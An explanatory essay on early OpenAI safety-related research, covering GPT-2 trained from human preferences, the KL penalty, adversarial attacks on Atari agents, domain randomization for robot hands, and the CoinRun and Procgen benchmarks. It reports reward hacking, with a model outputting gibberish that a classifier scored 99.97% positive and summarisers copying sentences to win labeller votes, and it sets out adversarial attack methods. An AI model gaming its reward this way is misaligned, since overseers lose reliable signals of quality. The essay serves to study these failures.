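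A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and generates text by picking one token after another. GPT-2 had learned these probabilities from a large collection of web pages. The version in these experiments had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

### The tasks and the results

In two of the four tasks, the model extended a short passage from a book by 24 tokens. Workers from the labelling company Scale AI compared four continuations at a time, picking the most "positive and happy" in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.

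About 5,000 of these choices were enough for each style. Labellers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for the positive style and 86% for the descriptive one, and training on 20,000 choices gave no further improvement. In one scene where three people walk up to the counter of a police station, the original model had one of them ask to speak to an officer, while the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them".

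Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on an automatic score from a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time, so the automatic score did not fully capture what people wanted, even for something as simple as cheerfulness.

The other two tasks were summarising news articles and posts from Reddit, a discussion site whose users often end a long post with their own short summary. Each task took 60,000 choices. The next table shows how often labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to four alternatives.

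| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last two rows are odd. The model easily beat people, but lost to a rule that anyone could program in a minute.

### Starting from a model that can already write

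An Atari agent can start by pressing buttons at random, because in most games even poor play produces behaviour worth comparing. Random text is far less useful. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{113}$ possible 24-token continuations, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, so labellers had readable English to compare from the beginning. Pretraining served the same purpose as the expert's recordings in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The reward model also started from GPT-2, because scoring text requires knowledge of language.

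### The closeness penalty

A model that starts out writing good English may stop doing so during training, because training can exploit the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar text. To demonstrate this, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on the Amazon classifier's score without any constraint to keep it close to the original model. It answered every prompt in the published samples with the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this kind of output 99.97% positive.

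Their remedy was to subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text the model writes and $r$ is the reward model's score. The trained model writes $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the original model with probability $\rho(y \mid x)$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio, averaged over the trained model's writing, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so researchers usually call the penalty the KL penalty.

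This example compares a cheerful sentence with a string of gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores highly. It uses $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for the news summaries, and the other numbers are invented. The original model gives each of the 24 tokens of gibberish a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the trained model writes this string every time.

| | Cheerful sentence | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
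| Reward model's score, $r$ | 3 | 8 |
| Original probability, $\rho$ | $10^{-15}$ | $10^{-120}$ |
| New probability, $\pi$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1 |
| Log ratio | 6.9 | 276.3 |
| Penalty | 0.7 | 27.6 |
| Final reward, $R$ | 2.3 | −19.6 |

The gibberish wins by 5 points on the reward model's score and loses by about 22 after the penalty.

The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

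Training can therefore only multiply a text's original probability by a factor that depends on its score. For the gibberish, that factor is $e^{80}$, or about $10^{35}$, which still leaves a weight of only $10^{-85}$, compared with about $10^{-2}$ for the cheerful sentence.

A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, which allows higher scores but less natural text. For the two style tasks, the researchers adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the average log ratio near a target (10 for the positive style). At that target, a typical continuation was about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely to come from the trained model as from the original. The penalty was also part of the task, because labellers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

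Natasha Jaques and colleagues had already adapted this penalty from control theory in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). Two months before OpenAI's paper, they applied it to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). Their chatbots became more polite and cheerful while still producing plausible language. OpenAI combined the penalty with a larger pretrained model and a reward learned from direct human choices.

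The penalty can guard against reward hacking even when nobody knows the hack in advance, but it only works against hacks that the original model would have been very unlikely to write.

### Summaries that copied

The trained summarisers mostly copied. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of their output on Reddit and 98% on news. They were fairly clever about it, and almost never copied the opening words of a Reddit post that began with "hi" or "okay". (GPT-2 had skipped such openings before training too, so the reward model may not deserve the credit.)

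The researchers had neither requested nor prohibited copying. They told labellers to choose useful, accurate summaries that made sense on their own, and to mark down any information that wasn't in the text. Copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 29 and 26 of the copying model's summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 19 and 8 for the model that imitated human-written summaries. The second model paraphrased, but badly, often swapping people's names.

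Labellers also preferred the copies to summaries written by people, even though the researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and thought they captured the overall message better. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), attributes this to labellers wanting to work quickly, which they could do by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

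The Reddit result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, since some of the human-written summaries were jokes. One user summed up a long, heartfelt post about a singer as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The 84% on news articles is harder to explain away. Labellers and researchers also often disagreed. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. (Another passage in the paper puts the second figure at 46%.)

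OpenAI's data collection method made this hard to notice. Labellers judged new samples throughout training and had to return their answers within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale AI identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from their choices.

The closeness penalty did little to prevent copying, because copied sentences are good English. The original GPT-2 already copied about 8% of the sentences in its news summaries. Raising this to 98% makes copying about 12 times as likely, and the natural log of 12 is about 2.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting penalty is very roughly a quarter of a point per sentence, on a scale where the original model's summaries typically differ by about one point.

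Copying fits the 2016 definition of reward hacking, since the model scored well in a way that defeated the purpose of a summary. The researchers wanted real summaries, but their written instructions left that out. One could object that the model followed those instructions, and that copied sentences are better for a reader who mainly wants to avoid false statements.

The underlying cause was a problem of scalable oversight. Comparing four summaries with an article takes time, so labellers replaced careful judgement with a quicker one. Amodei and colleagues had expected designers to rely knowingly on signals that were easier to obtain. Here the labellers introduced such a signal themselves, and the researchers discovered it from the results.

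### The flipped sign

In the other failure, a programming error made while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people would like least.

This alone would normally have produced gibberish. If the whole reward changes sign, it becomes $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, and the model earns more by moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't give the algebra, but the two reversals probably cancelled out for the penalty:

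$$-\left(r + \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}\right) = -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Training therefore rewarded the model for writing the worst text it could in fluent English. The instructions for the positive style told labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

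"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. With one, any labeller could have stopped the training run.

The reward model and the penalty normally made the system safer, but they made this failure worse. The reward model had learned what people find objectionable, and the penalty kept the output readable. With a poor reward model or no penalty, the same bug would probably have produced harmless nonsense.

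This was an accident under the 2016 paper's definition, which covers implementation errors, but it doesn't illustrate any of the five problems. It wasn't reward hacking, because the model followed the reversed reward rather than exploiting a loophole. It also wasn't a problem of scalable oversight, because reading a handful of samples would have been enough to reveal the error. The remedy is careful engineering, which Amodei and colleagues mention only briefly, as one of many defences against reward hacking.

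### From agents to text

Side effects and safe exploration hardly came up when GPT-2 was trained on human preferences. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew its examples from robots, helicopters and power grids, whereas GPT-2 received a prompt, wrote at most 75 tokens, got a reward and moved on to another prompt. It had no physical surroundings to damage. It could also explore freely over two million training attempts, because a bad attempt could at worst upset a labeller. Amodei and colleagues had themselves written that systems which only output recommendations typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm".

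Reward hacking and scalable oversight became harder to study in one respect, because summaries, unlike Atari games, have no true score to check a learned reward against. Ziegler and colleagues had to evaluate their models with the same pool of labellers who had trained them, which they called "perilous". A 96% win rate could mean that the summaries were excellent or that the model had learned to exploit the labellers.

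As in the Atari experiments, training itself caused distributional shift for the reward model. The penalty limited this shift, and fresh labels helped the reward model adapt to it. Neither gave the model a way to indicate when inputs were too different from its training data for its predictions to be reliable, which the 2016 definition also requires.

The project was clearly safety work. OpenAI described its aim as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", and the paper presents language as a requirement for amplification and debate. The paper doesn't cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", although Amodei and Christiano co-wrote both. By 2019 the safety team seems to have been following its own programme more than the list of five problems.

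Text was a low-risk setting for exploration only while language models did nothing but write. Models that can run commands, like those in Gui's 2026 tests, can also cause damage while they explore.

### Later work on language models

OpenAI fixed the labelling first. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected judgements in large batches, trained the labellers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The team kept the penalty, and when they weakened it too far, the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed users' instructions on a wide range of tasks.

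Training on human feedback still typically includes the penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether to use it when a program checks the answers, as in mathematics. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better results without it, while *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that removing all constraints often leads to incoherent output. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the original model in the formula with a recent copy of the trained one. This lets the model keep improving, but many small, permitted steps can take it far from where it started.

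## Adversarial examples and robots trained in simulation

In the GPT-2 experiments, distributional shift was a by-product of training that the researchers tried to limit. Other researchers at OpenAI worked more directly on inputs unlike the training data, though they rarely called the problem distributional shift. Some altered images to make neural networks fail. Others trained a robot hand in simulation and then ran it in the real world, which no simulator reproduces exactly.

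### Chosen changes and broad ones

An adversarial example is a familiar input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. In distributional shift, the inputs change as a whole, and nobody chooses them to cause errors. A speech recogniser faces distributional shift when it moves from a quiet office to a busy street. If an attacker instead takes a recording from the office and adds a faint hiss, computed to make the recogniser mishear one word, the altered recording is an adversarial example.

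A system can cope well with distributional shift and badly with adversarial attacks, or the reverse. Distributional shift tests its typical performance in a new setting, while an attack tests its worst performance close to a familiar input.

Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial inputs mainly as a threat to learned rewards. If a neural network judges whether an office is clean, the cleaning robot may come across a scene that the network wrongly rates as spotless, even with no human attacker involved. Training will then reinforce the actions that led to that scene. They suggested using existing defences, but warned that these would address only some kinds of reward hacking. They listed attacks by malicious people under "security", a related topic outside the five problems.

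In 2017, Amodei hoped to see more work on adversarial examples and transparency, according to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a blogger's summary of a talk with him.

### Attacks on game-playing agents

Most research on adversarial examples had used image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested whether the same attacks work on agents trained by reinforcement learning. They used three learning algorithms to train agents on four Atari games, including *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. After training, they altered the game images just before the agents received them.

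They used a cheap method called the fast gradient sign method, which adds the following change to an image $x$:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters and $y$ for its choice of action. The loss $J$ is low when the agent strongly favours the action it would normally take. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack changes every pixel's brightness by the same small amount, $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss.

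A change this small can matter because there are so many pixels. The agent received the last four frames of the game, each 84 pixels square, which makes 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that a part of the network adds these numbers up after multiplying each by an invented weight of +0.1 or −0.1. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.001$ shifts the sum by

$$28{,}224 \times 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 2.8.$$

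Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically shifting the sum by only about 0.017. Real networks aren't this simple, but *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found adversarial changes about ten times as effective as random noise against such agents.

In many of the experiments by Huang and colleagues, $\epsilon = 0.001$ was enough to cut the agent's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so converting the altered image to that format makes it identical to the original. This makes the attack less threatening, because an attacker who could change only the picture on the screen couldn't make so small a change and would need to alter the agent's numerical input directly.

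Another version of the attack changes a few pixels by a lot. In *Pong*, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. For the same total change, this version reduced scores the most.

The attacker doesn't need a copy of the agent either. Huang and colleagues trained a separate agent on the same game, computed the changes that would mislead it, and used them on the original. This worked less well than attacking the original directly, but it still lowered scores considerably in most games, even when the two agents had learned with different algorithms. The researchers suggested someone might one day mislead a self-driving car by putting paint on the road.

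### Attacks that the defence didn't anticipate

The standard defence is adversarial training: attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answers for the altered inputs. This defence assumes that future attackers will use the same methods. Kang, Sun and colleagues compared that assumption to ignoring a mismatch between training and test data, and measured how badly it fails, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019).

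They trained 48 image classifiers against eight kinds of attack. Four of these were new, including one that adds artificial fog and one that adds snow. They scored a classifier $M$ against an attack $A$ at six strengths, $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_6$:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the classifier's accuracies under attack. The denominator is the sum of the best accuracies achieved by adversarial training against the same attack. A score of 50 means that the classifier was half as accurate as one trained against the attack.

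The next table gives some results from a revised version of the paper. An $L_\infty$ attack limits how much any single pixel can change, and an $L_2$ attack limits the size of the change across the whole image. The last column is the average score against six other attacks.

| Adversarial training | Accuracy on normal images | Score against $L_\infty$ attacks | Score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
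| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 4$ | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 16$ | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, $\epsilon = 32$ | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, $\epsilon = 2{,}400$ | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising $\epsilon$ from 4 to 16 made the classifier better against the attack it had trained on and worse against the others. A developer who tested only with $L_\infty$ attacks, as most did, would have thought the classifier trained with $\epsilon = 16$ was safer. Training against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks together took twice as much computation as training against $L_2$ alone, and raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

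Random fog, a form of distributional shift, hardly affected the classifiers, but they made confident mistakes when Kang and colleagues adjusted the fog to mislead them. Similarly, light snowflakes placed to mislead them did more harm than heavy random snowfall.

Adversarial training remains a standard defence. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes attacks as a common way to test robustness, and training on attacked inputs as a way to improve it.

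One of the more promising results in the 2019 study came from AugMix, which trains a classifier on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, without adversarial training. It raised one standard network's score against the six attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on normal images. This is far below 50.7, but random variety had helped against attacks that nobody had prepared for. OpenAI's robotics researchers had been relying on random variety since 2017.

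### Varying the simulator

Reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, which is impractical on a real robot. It can also be dangerous, because the robot starts by moving at random. Training in simulation avoids both problems, and Amodei and colleagues had recommended it as one approach to safe exploration. But friction, lighting, wear and much else differ between the simulator and the real world, a mismatch roboticists call the reality gap. In the notation of the 2016 paper, the simulator is $p_0$ and the real world is $p^*$.

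One way to close the gap is to make the simulator more accurate. Another, domain randomization, is to vary the simulator so widely that the real world looks like just another variant. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* on a network that locates objects on a table. They trained it on crude computer-generated scenes, most of which looked nothing like a real room, with random colours, patterns, lights, camera positions and clutter.

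On 480 real photographs of eight simple shapes, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot that used its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, often from a cluttered table. The network performed much worse when trained with fewer than 1,000 different textures. When Tobin and colleagues left other objects out of the training images, the error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

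### The hand that turns a block

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used the same approach for movement. A robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints had to turn a block on its palm to one given orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over one turn, or completed 50 turns.

The researchers trained the hand's controller entirely in simulation. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for physical properties such as the block's size, the weight of its parts and the friction of its surfaces. It also added delays, sensor errors and small random pushes. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience in a fixed simulation and about 100 years with all these variations, which took 50 hours on OpenAI's computers.

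| Training | Median turns on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All variations | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 |
| No delays, pushes or similar effects | 2 |
| No variations at all | 0 |

Each row covers only ten trials, and their results differed widely. With all variations, the best trial reached 50 turns and the worst reached one. The median in simulation was 50, so the reality gap was still large.

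The controller also had a memory, which let it adjust to the block it was holding. A controller without one managed a median of 3 to 3.5 turns. After the controller had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory held enough information to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although the controller had not been trained to record this.

The failures show that domain randomization is limited by what people think to vary. The block sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. The researchers also tried a ball and got only a few turns in a row, perhaps because they hadn't varied how objects roll. Similarly, a designer writing penalties for side effects may think of vases but forget electrical sockets.

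### The Rubik's Cube

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated part of the choice. People still picked the properties to vary, but a method called automatic domain randomization decided how widely to vary them. Each property, such as the size of the cube, had a lower limit $\phi^L$ and an upper limit $\phi^H$. At first the limits were equal, so the hand trained in one fixed simulation. From time to time, the system set a property to one of its limits and measured the hand's average performance, $\bar p$. For an upper limit, the rule was

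$$\phi^H \leftarrow \begin{cases} \phi^H + \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \ge t_H \\ \phi^H - \Delta & \text{if } \bar p \le t_L \end{cases}$$

where $t_H$ and $t_L$ are thresholds for good and poor performance, and $\Delta$ is a small step. The simulation therefore became more varied only as fast as the hand could cope. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its real strength.

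An existing program computed the moves that would solve the cube, so the hand only had to carry them out. For a thoroughly scrambled cube, this took 43 steps, each either turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. The next table shows the results of ten trials for each policy, all with the same sequence of moves.

| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Mean steps completed | Completed half | Completed all 43 |
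|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set by hand | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% stands for two successful trials. It looks low, but long sequences are unforgiving. If every step were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 96.3% per step would give

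$$0.963^{43} \approx 0.20.$$

To complete the sequence 95% of the time, the hand would need to succeed at almost 99.9% of steps.

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the hand in ways it had never encountered in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each disturbance. But the researchers didn't count successes, so the tests don't show how much worse it performed.

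Akkaya and colleagues measured the effects of disturbance more carefully in simulation, over 10,000 trials. The hand's first flip of the cube was its slowest, and it then got about 1.6 seconds faster, reaching around 4 seconds per flip. When they disabled a random joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then declined as the hand adjusted, but it never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been disabled from the start. They suspected that the network's memory already held a fixed description of the undamaged hand.

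The clearest evidence about distributional shift came from a rerun of the 2018 block experiment. OpenAI had since modified the hand, its cage and its simulator, and the old controller's median fell from 13 turns to 2. A new controller, trained with the old, manually set limits on variation, reached a median of 50 in simulation but 1 on the real hand. The best controller trained with automatic limits reached 42 on the real hand. Wider variation clearly helped, though that controller had also trained for longer and with more computing power. The rerun also showed that a high score in simulation is a poor predictor of whether a controller will work on a real robot.

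### Knowing when performance is bad

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested training on many distributions as one remedy. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a system that worked on all of them would also work on a new one, and one of the researchers had seen this happen with speech recognisers. They added that it would still be important to detect situations the training hadn't covered, and to respond appropriately. Domain randomization is a good test of whether training on many distributions helps a system work on a new one.

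None of these projects measured whether a system could signal that it might be wrong. The attack studies counted points in games and correct labels, and the robot studies measured distances, grasps and completed steps. A classifier that mislabelled a foggy picture with 99% confidence got the same score as one that mislabelled it with 30% confidence, although only the lower confidence gave any warning of the error.

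The robot hand's memory came closest to detecting conditions the hand couldn't handle. It held information about the cube's size, but this doesn't show that the controller could detect when it was about to drop the cube. The hand also tried again when the cube slipped, but this shows only that it reacted to a failed move. On the real robot, the hand was more likely to drop the cube after spending a while on a difficult turn. A cautious system would have stopped or asked for help at that point, but the hand had no way to do either.

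OpenAI had some of what it needed for such a test. The researchers had trained a small network to predict the cube's size from the controller's memory, and they could have trained another to predict drops. They also had a network that estimated how much reward the hand would still earn, and a falling estimate might have served as a warning. However, they needed this network only for training, so they had given it exact information available only in the simulator. It would have needed changes before it could run on the real robot.

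None of this work seems to have come from the safety team's core either. Neither Amodei nor Christiano, its only two members in July 2017, co-wrote any of the five OpenAI papers. The three robot papers present their subject as robotics. Huang and colleagues wrote about attackers rather than accidents, a topic the 2016 paper classed as security. The study of unforeseen attacks has the closest ties to the five problems. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its two OpenAI authors, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the study explicitly connects attacks with distributional shift. But it describes its purpose as testing defences, not as continuing the 2016 agenda.

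Newer robots check some of their own work. *FINGR* (2026) describes a robot hand that solves real Rubik's Cubes and inspects the cube after each sequence of moves. If the faces are out of line, the hand straightens them and replans from the cube's observed state. This catches mistakes after they happen, which is different from recognising beforehand that a situation is too unfamiliar to handle.

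## CoinRun and Procgen as tests of distributional shift

In 2018 researchers still usually tested game-playing agents on the levels used for training, so nobody could tell from a high score whether an agent had learned to play or had memorised the levels. OpenAI researchers built three benchmarks that kept training and test levels separate: a set of *Sonic the Hedgehog* levels, a simple game called CoinRun, and a collection of sixteen games called Procgen.

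### Sonic levels held back for testing

Gym Retro, OpenAI's replacement for Universe, runs old console games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator advances the game only when the agent acts, and it reads the score from the console's memory instead of the screen. The April 2018 version had 30 Sega games, and that May OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) announced more than 1,000 games.

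In *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), Nichol, Pfau and colleagues complained that reinforcement learning research tends to "train on the test set". They took 58 levels from three Sonic games and kept 11 for testing. The games group their levels, called acts, into zones, and acts in the same zone share scenery but have different layouts. Each test level came from a zone with more than one act, so agents mostly met familiar objects in a new arrangement.

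The agent earned points for moving right and lost them for moving left, so running in circles gained nothing. But some levels require a long detour to the left. The researchers therefore rewarded their own agents only for getting further right than they had been before. This removed the penalty for turning back, while running in circles still gained nothing.

An agent could practise on each test level for a million time steps, about 18 hours of play, and was scored on its average performance over all that practice. Four people also played each test level for an hour, after two hours on the training levels. PPO and Rainbow in the next table are standard learning algorithms. JERK is a script that doesn't use the screen image. It runs right, jumps at random and repeats whatever has worked.

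| Player | Used the training levels | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | 7,438 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| Rainbow | No | 2,749 |
| JERK | No | 1,904 |
| PPO | No | 1,489 |

The training levels doubled PPO's score, but the best agent that used them scored only 14% higher than the best agent that didn't. Results varied a lot between zones. In Green Hill Zone, PPO scored 8,769 after training on the zone's other two acts, compared with 8,166 for the human players. In Hydrocity Zone, where it had also trained on another act, it scored 1,250 compared with their 7,146.

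OpenAI then ran a public contest and reported the results in June 2018. Contestants could see their agents' scores on a few test levels and might have tuned the agents to them, so the final round used 11 new levels by skilled designers. The best of the 229 teams that submitted an agent scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000, compared with 4,070 for OpenAI's own PPO agent. The runner-up scored 4,446 without using the training levels.

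### CoinRun

Sonic had too few levels to show how much training variety an agent needs. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced CoinRun, a game whose levels are generated by a program. In each level, a character starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin at the far right, avoiding saws, monsters and chasms. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A number called a seed determines each level, and there are about 4 billion seeds.

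The generalization gap is an agent's performance on its training levels minus its performance on unseen levels. Cobbe and colleagues measured it for training sets of different sizes, using a small network common in Atari research and a deeper one called IMPALA. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The next table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
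|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 training levels, the gap was 27 percentage points for the small network and 19 for the deeper one. With 4,000, it was still 12 points for the small network but less than 2 for the deeper one. The deeper network's smaller gap may be surprising, because a bigger network has more room to memorise levels. An even larger version did better still, with diminishing gains.

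These agents had plenty of opportunity to memorise. An episode lasted about 100 steps, so an agent with 100 training levels played each of them some 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 played each about 160 times. (OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the announcement of the work, puts the range at "thousands to millions", which seems too high.)

Cobbe and colleagues also tested several kinds of regularization, meaning changes to training that discourage memorising, using 500 levels in each test. Penalising large weights in the network narrowed the gap. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also narrowed it, but by less. Covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles improved scores on unseen levels too. The researchers compared this to the domain randomization that OpenAI's robotics team used. The most effective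 change was to add randomness to the agent's actions, for example by sometimes replacing its chosen action with a random one. This makes memorising a sequence of moves of little use, because the random actions keep interrupting the sequence.

In two other games, agents needed more training levels to generalize. One was a maze in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. The other game, CoinRun-Platforms, scattered several coins at random across each level.

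### Procgen

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to sixteen games, including CoinRun. In three of the others, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, a fish eats smaller fish, and a thief collects keys to reach a gem.

The standard test trains an agent on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps and then measures its score on levels from the game's full range. This takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A cheaper version uses 200 easier levels and 25 million steps, and takes about three hours. To average over games with different scoring, the researchers rescale each score $R$:

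$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best possible score, and $R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. CoinRun gives 10 points for the coin, and its $R_{\min}$ is 5, so a blind agent gets the coin in about half of the levels. This makes the earlier CoinRun results less impressive, because an agent that solved 67% of unseen levels after training on 100 had probably learned little more than to run right and jump.

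In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted small training sets, learning the particular levels instead of how to play. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen ones. In many games, a larger training set also raised the score on the training levels, perhaps because easy levels taught skills that harder ones required. Making the network four times as wide, which gives it about 16 times as many parameters, improved results on unseen levels.

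In one experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order, much as in an ordinary Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels in most of the games. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about playing in general. This is a good reason to be suspicious of high scores on any benchmark with a fixed sequence of levels.

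### Whether the distribution shifted

These benchmarks exposed failures that ordinary testing would have missed. An agent that solves 99% of its training levels but fails on a third of new ones looks reliable if it is tested only on the training levels. The benchmarks also belong to research on transfer learning, some of which Amodei had described to Wiblin as slightly safety-motivated. Work can be useful for safety whatever its purpose. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey of both fields, argues that a method for one cause of distributional shift can also serve a specific safety goal.

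But CoinRun and Procgen leave out the shift itself. Let $p_0$ and $p^*$ again stand for the distributions in training and in use. Write $J_{\text{train}}$ for an agent's average performance on its training levels, $J_{p_0}$ for its performance on fresh levels from the same generator, and $J_{p^*}$ for its performance on levels from elsewhere. The total loss in performance has two parts:

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{p^*} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{train}} - J_{p_0})}_{\text{generalization gap}} + \underbrace{(J_{p_0} - J_{p^*})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

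CoinRun and Procgen measure only the generalization gap. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in the CoinRun paper that training and test levels "are drawn from the same distribution", which makes the gap a clean measure of overfitting. An agent trained on more levels can close the gap and still fail on levels that the generator would never produce.

This was a known risk. Justesen, Torrado and colleagues had found six months before CoinRun that agents trained on generated levels can overfit to the generator (*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, 2018). The Sonic contest was closer to a test for this, because its final levels came from different designers than its training levels.

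The benchmarks also do not test the other half of the 2016 definition, whether an agent can tell that it is failing. OpenAI could have tested this with little extra work. PPO trains part of the network, called the critic, to predict future reward. CoinRun gives a reward only for collecting the coin, so the critic's prediction is close to the probability of success, apart from a small discount for delay. These predictions could have been compared with the success rate on unseen levels, but none of the three papers includes this comparison.

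OpenAI's reinforcement learning researchers did this work, not its safety team. *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) says the benchmark had become the standard research platform of "the OpenAI RL team". Amodei, Christiano and Irving didn't co-author any of the three papers and aren't in the acknowledgements of the CoinRun and Procgen announcements. The Procgen announcement does thank Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam, who had just released OpenAI's Safety Gym with Amodei, for comments on the paper.

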